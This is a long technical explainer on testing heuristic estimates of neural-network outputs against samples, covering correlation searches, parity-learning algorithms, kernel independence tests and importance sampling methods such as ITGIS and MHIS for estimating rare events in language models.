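An estimate can be badly wrong even when the first layer looks right in every simple check. The Alignment Research Center credits Thomas Read with an example. Let h be a pseudorandom function of the input x that returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest. Although x determines h(x), the pattern is too complex for the estimator to detect. The first layer outputs x together with the bit y = h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if it equals y.

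The network always outputs 1 because y and the recomputed h(x) are always equal. But the estimator has to treat y as a uniformly random bit independent of x. At the second layer, it treats the recomputed h(x) as another independent random bit, so it estimates a 0.5 probability that the two are equal.

At the first layer, the samples closely match the predictions that the bit y averages 0.5 and has zero covariance with each bit of x. At the second layer, ten runs are enough to reveal the error, since ten outputs of 1 in a row would have a probability of about one in a thousand if the estimate were right. Restarting the estimate from the first layer's sampled statistics gives 0.5 again, so the procedure assigns the whole error to the second layer.

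Someone who then studied only the second layer would not find the cause, because treating h(x) as a coin toss is reasonable in either layer alone. The mistake is to treat the same bit as two independent coin tosses, one in each layer. The Center points out more generally that every layer adds an approximation, and that the method implicitly assumes the approximation errors are uncorrelated between layers. When two layers process the same information in similar ways, their errors can be correlated, and the estimate leaves that correlation out.

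Dividing the network more finely can help. If the tester splits the second layer in two, so that the first part stores the recomputed bit y′ and the second makes the comparison, y and y′ appear in the same list of activations. The estimator predicts a covariance of 0 between them, but the sampled covariance is 1/4, which identifies the pair. This works only if the network stores the bit in a recognisable form. If it instead stored y XOR r and r separately, where r is an unrelated random bit, no two of the three bits y XOR r, r and y′ would covary, and the relation would appear only in an average over all three.

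The Center hopes to fix the error by detecting that both layers compute h(x) and modelling h(x) as a single coin toss that they share. The estimate then becomes 1. An estimator that discards information about each layer after moving to the next cannot do this, so the Center concludes that the model has to cover the activations of all layers at once.

### Impossible activations

A model of all the layers at once has a different problem, illustrated by an example the Center credits to Eric Neyman. In a real run, each layer's activations are exactly what that layer computes from the numbers it receives. A probability distribution over complete sets of activations either allows some sets that no input could produce or rules out all such sets.

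A network can contain consistency checks, such as Read's comparison of y with h(x), that pass on every real input but would sometimes fail under the model. If the output depends on whether they pass, the estimate may have very little to do with what the network does.

Suppose instead that the distribution allows only sets of activations that some input produces. Then it is equivalent to a distribution over inputs, and the estimate is the exact average over those inputs. This is too restrictive. Take a function on N possible inputs that is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one input, and suppose that no feasible computation can tell which. A reasonable estimate of its mean is 1/(2N), halfway between 0 and 1/N. But the estimate can be positive only if the distribution includes an input on which the function is 1. Since it is infeasible to tell whether such an input exists,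 the estimate will generally have to be 0. Plain sampling has the same limitation because it also uses only activations from real inputs.

The Center tentatively proposes keeping only summaries, such as means and covariances, instead of the full distribution. These summaries might not match any possible distribution, which is acceptable as long as the estimator has detected no specific contradiction among them. Such contradictions do occur in practice. For example, the less compute-intensive version of covariance propagation can produce negative averages of squares.

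Neyman's objection is a problem for building a better estimator, but it doesn't affect the comparison with samples. Sampled activations come from real inputs and are always consistent, so a significant gap between them and the prediction is still evidence against the prediction.

### An experiment on small recurrent networks

Wu tested a more elaborate estimator of this type on 16 recurrent networks, which read their input one number at a time and update a short list of activations after each. Each network had 3 to 6 neurons and fewer than 100 parameters. It read 4, 5, 6 or 8 standard normal numbers and had to give the position of the second-largest. Wu used the estimator to estimate each network's accuracy.

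A single Gaussian describes ReLU outputs poorly, so Wu used a mixture of many. At each ReLU, the estimator splits every Gaussian into two cases, depending on whether the neuron's input is positive or negative. It calculates the probability, mean and covariance of each case and fits a new Gaussian to it. The number of Gaussians would double with every neuron, so the estimator keeps only the 10,000 most probable.

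Wu wanted the estimate mainly for training, because it changes smoothly with a network's weights and so indicates which way to adjust them. Sampled accuracy can't be used this way, because a small change in the weights almost never changes which sampled inputs the network gets right. For each network size, Wu trained five networks with cross-entropy loss, the standard training target, and kept the most accurate. He then trained that network further to raise its estimated accuracy, and measured the true accuracy by sampling.

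Accuracy rose in 11 of the 16 networks, by up to 3.3 percentage points, and fell in the other five, by up to 3.1. The average change was a gain of about 0.5 points. A smoothed version of the sampled accuracy raised accuracy in 14 networks, with an average gain of about 1.6 points, and beat the estimator in 13 of the 16 comparisons.

For networks that read only three numbers, Wu could calculate the accuracy exactly. Training on the exact value raised one network's accuracy by 1.6 points, from 83.8 to 85.4 per cent, compared with a gain of 0.9 points from the smoothed sampling target. This is only weak evidence that the approximations limit the larger-scale estimator, because a smaller network gained just 0.06 points from the exact value.

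Wu reports that the mixture's estimate of accuracy was consistently too low by many percentage points, so it would immediately fail a comparison with samples. The estimate was still good enough for training because it rose and fell with the true accuracy. In the network with three neurons and four inputs, training on it raised accuracy from 43.3 to about 45.3 per cent, the best result of any method for that size.

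The mixture also has the inconsistency that Neyman's objection describes. Wu notes that it gives some probability to cases in which the number labelled second-largest is not. The exact calculation for a network with three neurons and three inputs divides the inputs into 3,072 cases, according to which neurons are active at each step and which numbers are largest and second-largest. Of these, 97.7 per cent can never occur because their conditions conflict, but covariance propagation with ordinary Gaussians gives each of these impossible cases a positive probability. The result also depends on the order in which the estimator applies the conditions. Either problem could contribute to the underestimate, as could the discarded Gaussians, and comparing the final accuracy with samples would not show which of them did.

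## Searching for low-degree correlations

A tester can also search the samples for dependence without an estimator that makes predictions inside the network. If a layer's activations were independent, the product of any two or more of them, each with its mean subtracted, would average to zero. If the average differs from zero by more than sampling error, the activations have a correlation that the presumption of independence leaves out. Testing one product is easy, but a layer has a huge number of them.

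### Degree

Subtracting a variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives it mean 0 and variance 1. The average product of two variables scaled this way is their correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The degree of a correlation is the number of variables that must be multiplied together before the dependence shows in an average. Two copies of the same bit have a correlation of degree two, and the earlier example of two coin tosses and their product has one of degree three.

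For two or three scaled variables, the average product equals the joint cumulant, because every other term in the cumulant formula contains a mean, which is now zero. With four variables, pairs also contribute:

E[ABCD] = κ(A,B,C,D) + E[AB]E[CD] + E[AC]E[BD] + E[AD]E[BC].

If A always equals B, C always equals D, and the two pairs are independent, the average of ABCD is 1 but the fourth cumulant is 0. A search at degree four or above should therefore subtract the contribution of lower-degree correlations, or it will keep returning the same pairs.

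A variable can also appear more than once in a cumulant. Christiano and colleagues say that n variables have "no n-way interactions" if every cumulant that involves all of them and no others is zero, including cumulants that repeat a variable. In the small ReLU network of the previous section, A + B was the absolute value of the input X. The correlation between A + B and X is zero, because positive and negative inputs cancel, but the correlation between A + B and X² is 0.94. This dependence has degree three because X counts twice.

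When bits are scored +1 or −1, a product never needs to include the same bit twice, because the square of a bit is always 1. Any function of n independent fair bits is a sum of products of different bits, each multiplied by a number called a Fourier coefficient. A product's coefficient is the average, over all inputs, of the function times that product, so a tester who correlates an output with products of inputs is measuring Fourier coefficients. If the output is also +1 or −1, the squares of its coefficients add up to 1, so it can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with at most 100 products.

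For standard normal inputs, the Hermite polynomials x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on replace the products of bits. Any two of them are uncorrelated, so each coefficient again measures a separate part of the dependence. The degree is the total power of the inputs. In both cases, if the output also counts as a variable, a coefficient of degree d is a correlation of degree d + 1.

### How large a chance correlation can be

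Suppose a layer has 512 activations and the tester draws 65,536 samples. If the activations are independent, each average product has a standard error of 1/√65,536, or about 0.004. But with 130,816 pairs and about 22.2 million triples, the largest average will be several standard errors from zero by chance.

For products that are always +1 or −1, the probability that the average of N samples is at least t away from zero is at most 2exp(−Nt²/2). With M candidate products and a permitted false-alarm rate of α for the whole search, the Bonferroni correction sets this equal to α/M, which gives

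t = √(2 ln(2M/α) / N).

*An Illuminating Algorithm for the Light Bulb Problem* (Alman, 2018) uses the same two steps to show that unrelated pairs stay below a limit. With α at 5 per cent, the formula gives 0.022 for pairs and 0.025 for triples. It slightly overstates the tails of the bell curve, which gives 0.020 and 0.023 when used directly. The table uses the bell curve and counts one multiplication per candidate per sample.

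| Degree | Candidates among 512 variables | Largest chance correlation | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130,816 | 0.020 | 9 × 10^9 |
| 3 | 22.2 million | 0.023 | 1.5 × 10^12 |
| 4 | 2.8 billion | 0.026 | 1.9 × 10^14 |
| 10 | 3 × 10^20 | 0.038 | 2 × 10^25 |

There are 170 times as many triples as pairs, but the threshold is only 18 per cent higher. Solving the formula for N shows that the number of samples needed to detect a correlation ρ grows as ln(M)/ρ², while the computation grows in proportion to M. The number of samples is therefore rarely the obstacle at high degree. Checking every pair takes about half as many multiplications per sample as passing 512 activations to another layer of the same width, so it can be done routinely. Checking every triple takes as many multiplications as about 85 such layers, and checking every set of ten activations is infeasible.

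Finding even a perfect correlation also requires a minimum number of samples. Eight samples of a +1 or −1 variable can form only 256 patterns, so among 512 variables some unrelated ones would have to match exactly.

The threshold assumes that the samples are independent and that the tester chose the list of products in advance, but the products needn't be independent. Its weakest part is the bell-curve approximation. Suppose each of the 512 variables is a feature that is active on one input in a hundred. Two independent features are then active together about 6.6 times in 65,536 samples, and 20 joint activations are enough to pass the 0.020 threshold. Counts this small have a longer upper tail than the bell curve, so the tester should expect about two false alarms among the 130,816 pairs. Exact counts are better for such features, as they are for rare tokens.

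### Many small correlations

Any two of the twenty clauses that share x1 have a covariance of 1/64, and each clause has a variance of 7/64, so their correlation is only 1/7, or 0.143. With 190 pairs and 600 samples, the detection threshold is 0.149. Sampling error pushes nearly half of the pairs above it, so the search begins to work at roughly 600 samples. Detecting a particular pair 80 per cent of the time takes about 1,100. Yet accounting for x1 changes the estimated probability that all twenty clauses hold from 0.069 to 0.502, and five samples of the output are usually enough to show that the first estimate is wrong.

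Because all 190 correlations are positive, looking at each pair separately wastes most of the evidence. A tester could instead count the false clauses in each sample and calculate the variance of that count. Under independence, the variance would be 20 × 7/64, or about 2.2. The covariances between pairs raise it to about 8.1, and 20 samples are plenty to tell the two apart. This works because the correlations have the same sign and add up, whereas they would cancel if half were negative.

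The pairs don't explain the whole effect either. Putting the correct means and covariances into the cumulant formula, with all higher cumulants set to zero, gives an estimate of 1.31, which is too large to be a probability. Searching the triples would not help, because every product of three different clauses averages zero. The chance of each clause rises by 1/8 when x1 is true and falls by 1/8 when x1 is false, so the effects on a product of three cancel. For four clauses, the average product is 1/49, but the pairs alone imply 3/49, so the fourth cumulant is −2/49. Detecting it among the 4,845 sets of four would take more than 10,000 samples, whereas knowing that x1 appears in every clause would make the search unnecessary.

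### What pairs miss

Let x1, x2 and x3 be independent fair signs, each +1 or −1, and let A = x1x2, B = x2x3 and C = x1x3. Any two of these products are independent, so tests on pairs can't detect a correlation, even with unlimited samples. But each x appears twice in ABC, so ABC is always 1. All three products equal 1 when x1, x2 and x3 have the same sign, which happens with probability 1/4, rather than the 1/8 we would get by assuming the products are independent.

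Expanding (1 + A)(1 + B)(1 + C)/8, which is 1 when all three products are 1 and 0 otherwise, shows the source of the error. Every term with one or two of the products averages zero, which leaves 1/8 and ABC/8. The ABC/8 term is the triple correlation, and it doubles the answer from 1/8 to 1/4.

A search of triples finds this correlation easily. Even among 22.2 million triples, 30 samples are enough, because the chance that at least one unrelated triple has the same product in all 30 is below 5 per cent.

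### Parities and pseudorandom functions

Using more than three signs gives examples that a search of any fixed degree will miss. Let y be the product of k independent signs, which is their parity if the signs are written as bits. Any k of the k + 1 variables (y and the k signs) are independent, so the dependence appears only in the product of all of them.

If y is the parity of 10 unknown bits out of 512, then 74 samples are enough to single out the right set of bits. Each set is easy to check, but there are 3 × 10^20 of them. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an estimator for circuits could track particular large parities that matter to the circuit's behaviour. A tester who identifies a single candidate parity from the circuit's structure needs only about ten samples to confirm or reject it, even if it involves 100 bits.

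If the parity is exact, Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, can also find it quickly. With bits written as 0s and 1s, each sample gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, whose unknowns indicate which bits belong to the set. Slightly more than 512 samples are usually enough to determine the set, and solving the equations takes about 10^8 steps.

This shortcut fails when y is noisy. If y is wrong in 10 per cent of samples, the chance that 512 equations are all correct is about 4 × 10^-24. The correlation between y and the correct product is still 0.8, and about 160 samples would in principle be enough to identify that product among all products of ten variables. But nobody knows how to find it quickly in general. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) reports that every proposed algorithm for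 a parity of k out of n bits takes about n^(ck) steps, where c is a constant below 1. Whether any algorithm could take polynomial time when k grows with n is an open problem.

The search can be faster when there is less noise. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) gives a method that is faster than trying every set by a factor of about (1/η)^k, where η is the noise rate and k is the number of bits in the parity. With 10 per cent noise and ten bits, that is nominally a factor of ten billion. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (2026) covers a related problem with short equations. One of its methods for low noise uses the fact that any n + 1 equations in n unknowns are linearly dependent, so the left-hand sides of some of them must add up to zero. If the parity is real, the right-hand sides of those equations also add up to zero, unless noise has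 changed them.

The degree also depends on which variables the tester records. Suppose a circuit computes the parity of ten bits with a chain of nine XOR gates. A tester who records only the inputs and the output has to find a correlation of degree eleven. But the product of each gate's output and its two inputs always has the same sign, which is a correlation of degree three. A tester who records every gate can find these nine triples and combine them into the full parity. The same parity could be harder to find in a network that stores the intermediate results in a scrambled form.

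Pseudorandom functions are worse because they have no large coefficient at any degree. A random function of 100 bits has Fourier coefficients of typical size 2^-50, or about 10^-15, and detecting a correlation that small would take around 10^30 samples. By definition, no efficient test can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a random one, so no efficient search will find a correlation between its output and a product of its inputs. (A pair search can still find a bit that a network computes twice, because the two copies correlate with each other.)

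Nobody knows how often trained networks contain important correlations of high degree. Low-order cumulants dominate in wide networks with random weights, but the Alignment Research Center warns in *Competing with sampling* that they need not be the largest in a network with one hidden layer and worst-case output weights.

### Finding pairs without trying them all

In 1988, Leslie Valiant posed the light bulb problem, which is to find one correlated pair among n otherwise independent variables. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps. In *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas*, Gregory Valiant showed how to find the pair in about n^1.62 steps, even for weak correlations, when there are enough samples. Karppa, Kaski and Kohonen reduced this to n^1.582 in *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015).

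Alman's version is the easiest to follow. With 512 variables, it works roughly like this:

1. Divide the variables into 64 groups of eight, and compare the pairs inside each group directly.
2. Give each variable a random sign and add up the variables in each group, sample by sample.
3. Multiply every group sum by every other and average over the samples. If a correlated pair is split between two groups, the average for those groups contains its correlation.
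4. Repeat with new signs, and search inside the two groups whose average is most often large.

There are 2,016 pairs of groups, far fewer than the 130,816 pairs of variables. But each average also contains the chance correlations of 63 other pairs, so its noise is about eight times as large. Alman therefore raises the correlation of each pair to a power before adding. Suppose the real correlation is 0.1 and the others are at most 0.02. After squaring, the real one is 0.01 and the others are at most 0.0004. With random signs, 64 terms of that size add up to about 0.003, so the real pair stands out. The algorithm gets the sum of the powers without calculating each one, by multiplying samples together to create new, longer lists of numbers for each group.

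Grouping alone doesn't reduce the number of steps. There are n^(2/3) groups, and each needs a list of about n^(2/3) numbers to overcome the extra noise, so multiplying all the lists in the ordinary way still takes about n² steps. The saving comes from fast matrix multiplication, which multiplies two m × m matrices in about m^2.37 steps instead of m³. But the methods with the lowest exponents are impractical. Alman and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizations of Matrix Multiplication can solve the Light Bulb Problem*, note that practical algorithms usually have to build on very small matrices. With Strassen's method, which builds on 2 × 2 matrices, the search takes about n^1.872 steps. They reduce this to n^1.797 by using an operation that takes fewer steps but computes the matrix product only approximately.

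For 512 variables, an exponent of 1.797 would reduce n² by a factor of less than four, even before counting constants. Valiant's running time is also multiplied by a power of 1/ρ, which exceeds 50,000 when ρ is 0.1. For a single layer, a tester should just calculate all the correlations.

For strong correlations, hashing is simpler. The tester picks a few samples at random and compares only variables that have the same values in all of them. Two variables with a correlation of 0.9 agree in 95 per cent of samples, so the tester often compares them, while unrelated variables agree in only half. Alman and Zhang give the running time of the best such method as about n^(2/(1+ρ)), which is shorter than n^1.582 only for correlations above 0.264.

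Fast pair search is more useful at higher degree. Suppose y is a noisy parity of four unknown bits a, b, c and d. Then y times ab correlates with cd, so the tester can treat all 130,816 products of two bits as new variables and search for a correlated pair among them. Finding a parity of k bits by splitting it into halves this way takes about n^(0.81k) steps, compared with about n^k for trying every set. Valiant lowers the exponent to 0.80k with a related method. Both are faster than trying every set, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with k.

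These methods also assume that large correlations are rare. Valiant's more general theorem requires all but about n^1.3 pairs (around 3,300 for 512 variables) to have correlations below a fixed limit. *A Sub-Quadratic Time Algorithm for Robust Sparse Mean Estimation* (2024) restates the theorem with a running time that includes a term proportional to the number of pairs above the limit. If most pairs are above it, the algorithm is slower than comparing every pair. The twenty clauses are the extreme case because every pair has the same correlation, so none stands out.

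### Choosing the inputs

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which Kushilevitz and Mansour developed into a way of learning functions, finds all the large Fourier coefficients of an output, whatever their degree, but the tester must choose the inputs instead of drawing them at random.

The algorithm first divides all products of inputs into those that contain x1 and those that don't. It estimates the sum of squared coefficients in each half, discards a half if its sum is too small, then divides what remains according to whether the product contains x2, and so on. To estimate the sum for a given choice of which of the first j bits the product contains, the algorithm runs the network on two inputs whose first j bits are independent and whose remaining bits are identical. It multiplies the two outputs by each other and by the chosen bits from both inputs, then averages over many such pairs.

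The squared coefficients add up to 1, so at most 100 parts at any stage can contain a coefficient of 0.1 or more. With 512 inputs, the algorithm therefore has to estimate roughly 100,000 sums, whether a parity involves three bits or 300. The estimates have to be precise, which takes a few million pairs of runs at each stage, but all the parts at one stage can share those runs. Noise in the output is not a serious problem.

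The method assumes that the inputs are independent fair bits that the tester can set at will. This assumption fits a logic circuit better than a language model. To use the method on an inner layer, the tester would have to overwrite the activations, and the resulting combinations might never occur on real inputs. The method also finds only correlations between one output and its inputs, and it finds nothing in a pseudorandom function, which has no large coefficients.

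### Kernel tests

Correlations between fixed powers of two variables can miss a dependence that takes some other form. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) doesn't require choosing powers. For every pair of samples, the tester calculates how similar the two values of X are and how similar the two values of Y are, then centres these similarities and calculates their covariance. If samples with similar values of X also tend to have similar values of Y, the result is positive. A common measure of similarity, or kernel, is exp(−(x − x′)²/2s²), where s sets the scale. With this kernel, the exact HSIC is zero only if X and Y are independent. To see how large the estimate from samples can be by chance, the tester repeatedly shuffles the values of Y among the samples and recalculates it.

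HSIC detects the dependence between X and its absolute value, which ordinary correlation misses. It finds no dependence between A = x1x2 and B = x2x3, because they are independent. But each input to HSIC can also be a list of variables, and testing A and B together against C = x1x3 would detect the dependence. The direct calculation compares all pairs of samples. For 65,536 samples, that means about 4.3 billion similarities per variable, so testers usually use fewer samples or an approximation.

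A tester can in principle detect dependence of every degree at once by putting all the inputs into one long list, but the kernel gives high degrees very little weight. For bits scored +1 or −1, the kernel expands into products of bits, and the weight of a product of d bits is proportional to tanh(1/s²)^d. With 512 bits, a standard choice of scale makes s² about 1,000, so each extra bit divides the weight by about 1,000. If y is the product of three of the bits, the tester would need tens of millions of samples for the signal to match the noise from the other products, while trying every triple needs only 30 samples.

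### What a failed search says about hardness

In computational statistics, researchers use low-degree polynomials to predict whether any fast algorithm could detect a hidden structure. They compare data in which the structure has been planted at random with pure noise. Over all polynomials p of the data with degree at most D, they find the largest value of the average of p on the planted data divided by the square root of the average of p² on the noise. If this value stays bounded as the problem grows, no such polynomial can reliably separate the two kinds of data by its average value.

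The degree here counts factors from all the samples together. The sum of the fourth powers of the sampled pair correlations is a polynomial of degree eight, even though each correlation has degree two. A bound for D = 8 therefore covers more than a search of pairs. Researchers usually let D grow with the logarithm of the problem's size.

Such a bound is a theorem about polynomials. That every fast algorithm also fails is a conjecture, which requires restrictions on the problem, usually some symmetry and some noise. Noise matters because low-degree polynomials can fail on exact parity, where Gaussian elimination succeeds. Statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages of functions of a single sample, have a similar limitation. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting* notes that they need exponential time to learn parities, and describes Gaussian elimination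 as the only notable exception so far to the rule that efficiently learnable functions are also learnable with statistical queries.

These results apply to structure planted at random and an algorithm that sees only the data. A tester checking a heuristic estimate has one particular network and can read its weights. A parity that is infeasible to find from samples could be obvious from the wiring, as in the chain of XOR gates, so a hardness result for samples doesn't prove that the tester can't find the correlation.

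## Importance sampling for events too rare to observe

In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a detector reports a catastrophe only if a model's output meets three conditions, each of which holds for one random input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10^-18, and plain sampling would take about 10^18 runs to find one such input. But that probability can be estimated with about three million runs, using a million to roughly estimate the probability of each condition and then multiplying the results.

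The example assumes that someone already knows from the model's structure that the conditions are independent. The three million runs hardly test whether they are independent, because each condition will hold only about three times even if every run checks all three. Suppose the second holds in 1 per cent of the cases where the first does, and the third in 1 per cent of the cases where the first two do. The true probability is then 10^-10, a hundred million times the estimate. Yet the three million runs have only a 3 per cent chance of including an input on which the first two conditions both hold.

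To test whether the conditions are independent, the tester needs many inputs on which at least one of them holds. Importance sampling supplies these inputs by drawing from an altered distribution, called the proposal distribution, in which they are more common. It then reweights each draw so that the average stays correct.

### The identity

Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Let f(x) be 1 if the event happens on x and 0 otherwise. The event's probability μ is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all inputs, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

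μ = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from q, so the tester draws N inputs from q, weights each by w(x) = p(x)/q(x), adds up the weights of the inputs on which the event happens, and divides by N. An input that is ten times as likely under q as under p counts for a tenth as much. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every input on which the event can happen.

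The choice of q does affect the variance of the estimate. The variance of each term is the average of w²f under q, minus μ². It would be zero if q produced only inputs on which the event happens, in their original proportions, because every weight would then equal μ. Nobody can use this ideal proposal directly, since calculating its weights requires knowing μ, but a good proposal comes close to it.

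For example, a standard normal X exceeds 10 with probability 7.6 × 10^-24. If the tester draws from a bell curve centred on 10 instead, about half the draws exceed 10, and a draw at x gets the weight exp(50 − 10x). With 10,000 draws, the standard error is about 3.4 per cent of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 10^26 draws to be as accurate.

### Sampling inside a flagged region

Suppose events A and B each have probability 10^-3. If they were independent, both would happen together with probability 10^-6, but the true probability is 10^-4. An earlier check has marked the inputs on which A happens as a flagged region, a set of inputs likely to violate the independence assumption.

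The tester draws 1,000 inputs from within A. B happens on about 100 of them, compared with about one if A and B were independent. Within A, q(x) = p(x)/P(A), so every weight equals P(A), and the estimated probability of both events is 10^-3 × 100/1,000 = 10^-4. The standard error is about 9.5 per cent of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 million draws to match that precision.

Detecting the correlation takes far fewer draws than measuring it. Suppose the tester draws 16 inputs from A and rejects independence if B happens on any of them. If the events were independent, the test would reject independence 1.6 per cent of the time. For these events, it does so 81 per cent of the time.

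The tester gets this gain only if they can draw from A directly. That is easy when A is a simple condition on the input. For example, if A means that the first ten bits are all 1, the tester sets those bits to 1 and draws the rest at random, and the weight is 1/1,024. But if A means that some feature deep in a network is active, the obvious method is rejection, drawing ordinary inputs and discarding those outside A. Getting 1,000 inputs this way takes about a million draws, and a million plain draws would contain about 100 joint cases anyway. Rejection saves work only when checking for A takes much less computation than a full run, for instance when A depends on an early layer and the tester can stop there.

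The tester also needs P(A). If the tester estimates it from 100,000 plain samples, about 100 fall in A, so the estimate has an error of about 10 per cent. This raises the error of the joint estimate from 9.5 to about 14 per cent.

### The rest of the input space

The event "both A and B" can only happen inside A, so the flagged region covers all of it. A region usually covers only part of the event. If the tester wants the probability of B alone, the total is

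P(B) = P(A) P(B given A) + P(not A) P(B given not A) = 0.0001 + 0.0009.

Sampling only the flagged region gives about 10^-4, a tenth of the correct answer, and more draws don't change this. Apart from sampling error, the result is a lower bound, because the omitted part can't be negative.

To get the whole probability, the tester samples both parts and adds the results. With 1,000 draws inside A and 10,000 outside, the first part has a standard error of about 10^-5 and the second about 3 × 10^-4. Nearly all the error comes from outside the region, so more draws inside it would barely reduce the total. A flagged region helps a lot only if it contains most of the event. Here, even the best split, which puts 99 per cent of the draws outside, lowers the variance by only 8 per cent compared with plain sampling.

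If 10,000 draws from outside the flagged region contain no case of a very rare event, the 3/N rule still allows a probability of up to about 3 × 10^-4 there. An estimate of 10^-12 inside the region is therefore no evidence that the overall probability is that small.

### Limiting the weights

A proposal that makes some inputs much rarer than they were gives those inputs enormous weights. If the event happens on one of them, a single draw can dominate the estimate. The usual protection is to mix in the original distribution. The tester draws from p with probability α and from some other distribution r the rest of the time, so that

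q(x) = α p(x) + (1 − α) r(x).

Since q(x) is at least αp(x), no weight exceeds 1/α. The average of w²f is then at most μ/α, so for a rare event, N draws from the mixture are at worst about as good as αN draws from p. With α = 1/2, the tester risks wasting about half of the draws.

Suppose we estimate the probability of B from 2,000 draws, half from the original distribution and half from within A. The formula gives inputs inside A a weight of about 0.002 and all others a weight of 2. A typical run has about 100 cases of B inside A, with a total weight of 0.2, and perhaps one outside, with a weight of 2. The estimate is then 2.2/2,000, or 0.0011, which is close to the true 0.001 but depends almost entirely on the one draw outside A.

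### Effective sample size and confident zeros

The effective sample size shows this problem in a single number. For a set of weights it is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which equals the number of draws when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when one weight dominates. For a rare event, the useful version includes only the draws on which the event happened, since only they enter the estimate. One divided by its square root is then roughly the relative standard error. In the run just described, 101 cases of B have an effective sample size of about 1.2. The 10,000 draws centred on 10 include about 5,000 values above 10, with an effective sample size of about 780.

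A low effective sample size is a warning, but an estimate can be badly wrong even when the effective sample size is high. In about 41 per cent of runs of the mixture, no case of B turns up outside A. The tester then sees about 100 cases with equal weights, which gives an effective sample size of 100 and an estimate of 10^-4 with an apparent error of about 10 per cent, although the estimate is only a tenth of the true value. The effective sample size is calculated only from the cases that turned up, so it doesn't show whether the draws missed a kind of case.

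The same problem can make both the estimate and its calculated standard error 0. Suppose the event is that X is below −10, but the tester still draws from the bell curve centred on 10. The chance that a given draw falls below −10 is about 10^-89, so every term is 0, although the true probability is 7.6 × 10^-24. If the event is that X is either below −10 or above 10, the estimate is about half the true value, but its calculated standard error is still a few per cent.

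Averaging the weights of all the draws is a partial check on whether q covers the whole of p, because the true average of w is 1 if it does. Draws from within A alone have an average weight of 0.001, because they cover only a thousandth of the original distribution. The mixture's average is about 1 even in runs that miss every case outside A, so the check fails to detect those runs. However, about αN of the mixture's draws are plain samples, so finding no cases rules out probabilities above roughly 3/(αN).

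### ITGIS

In these examples the tester already knew which inputs to sample more often. Wu and Hilton developed two algorithms that construct the proposal automatically for a language model. The inputs have a fixed number of tokens, each drawn independently from a known distribution, and the event is that a chosen target token gets the model's highest score, or logit. M(x) denotes the target's logit on input x.

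Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token in each position separately:

q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) · exp(s_i(x_i)/T).

Here s_i(x_i) measures how much the token x_i in position i tends to raise M, and the temperature T controls how strongly the proposal favours tokens with high scores. The scores are averages over inputs sampled from the proposal, which itself depends on the scores, so the algorithm has to build up both together.

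1. Start with all scores at zero, which makes the proposal the same as the original distribution.
2. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal and calculate the gradient of M for each. For every position and token, the gradient gives a linear approximation of how much M would change if that token were there.
3. Average these gradients with those of earlier rounds, reducing the influence of each older round by a factor of 0.9, and use the result as the new scores.
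4. Calculate the importance sampling estimate from this round's 256 inputs, using the proposal that produced them.
5. Repeat for 256 rounds and average the estimates.

This takes 65,536 model runs plus the backward passes for the gradients. Wu and Hilton chose T from nine values between 0.2 and 5, using target tokens with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-3, which are easier to measure than those in the final test.

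An input's weight is the product of p_i/q_i over all positions, so moderate changes at each position can produce extreme weights. If the squared ratio averages 1.5 at each of 33 positions, the squared weight of the whole input averages about 650,000.

ITGIS also misses interactions between tokens. Wu and Hilton's example is a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common tokens. A token in the last position raises the logit only if the token before it matches, which is equally likely for every token. The scores are therefore equal, and the proposal stays the same as the original distribution in both positions. If the algorithm did drift towards one token in both positions, it would sample that matching pair but rarely the other 999.

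An importance sampler whose proposal distribution treats tokens as independent is least likely to find the event when the event depends on a relation between tokens. A heuristic estimate that assumes independence is also most likely to be wrong in those cases, so this is a serious weakness in a method for checking such estimates.

### MHIS

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) weights whole inputs instead of separate tokens:

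q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x)/T).

An input with two matching tokens now becomes more likely as a pair. But nobody can draw from this distribution directly, because turning it into probabilities requires a sum over every possible input. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids the sum by taking a random walk through the inputs. At each step it does the following:

1. Choose a position at random and calculate the gradient of M there.
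2. Draw a replacement token from a step distribution, which favours tokens that were common in the original distribution and that the gradient predicts will raise M.
3. Calculate r = q(x′)φ(x given x′) / (q(x)φ(x′ given x)), where x is the current input, x′ is the suggested one and φ is the step distribution.
4. Move to x′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is above 1. Otherwise stay at x.

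The unknown sum appears in both q(x′) and q(x), so it cancels in their ratio. After enough steps, the walk visits inputs in proportion to q. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks for each target token. Each walk starts from an ordinary input, so they discarded its first 1,024 steps and recorded the next 2,048.

The missing constant Z is the average of exp(M/T) over the original distribution, and the weight p/q is Z·exp(−M/T). (The last line of the paper's pseudocode mistakenly gives the reciprocal.) Wu and Hilton estimate Z from the walk, as one divided by the average of exp(−M/T) over the recorded inputs. The estimate of the target's probability is then the sum of exp(−M/T) over the recorded inputs that produce the target, divided by the same sum over all recorded inputs.

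This ratio is 0 if no recorded input produces the target, and 1 if every recorded input does, however rare the target is. The walks therefore have to keep returning to ordinary inputs as well as finding the rare ones. Wu and Hilton report that how they estimate Z makes little difference in practice and that most of the error comes from other steps.

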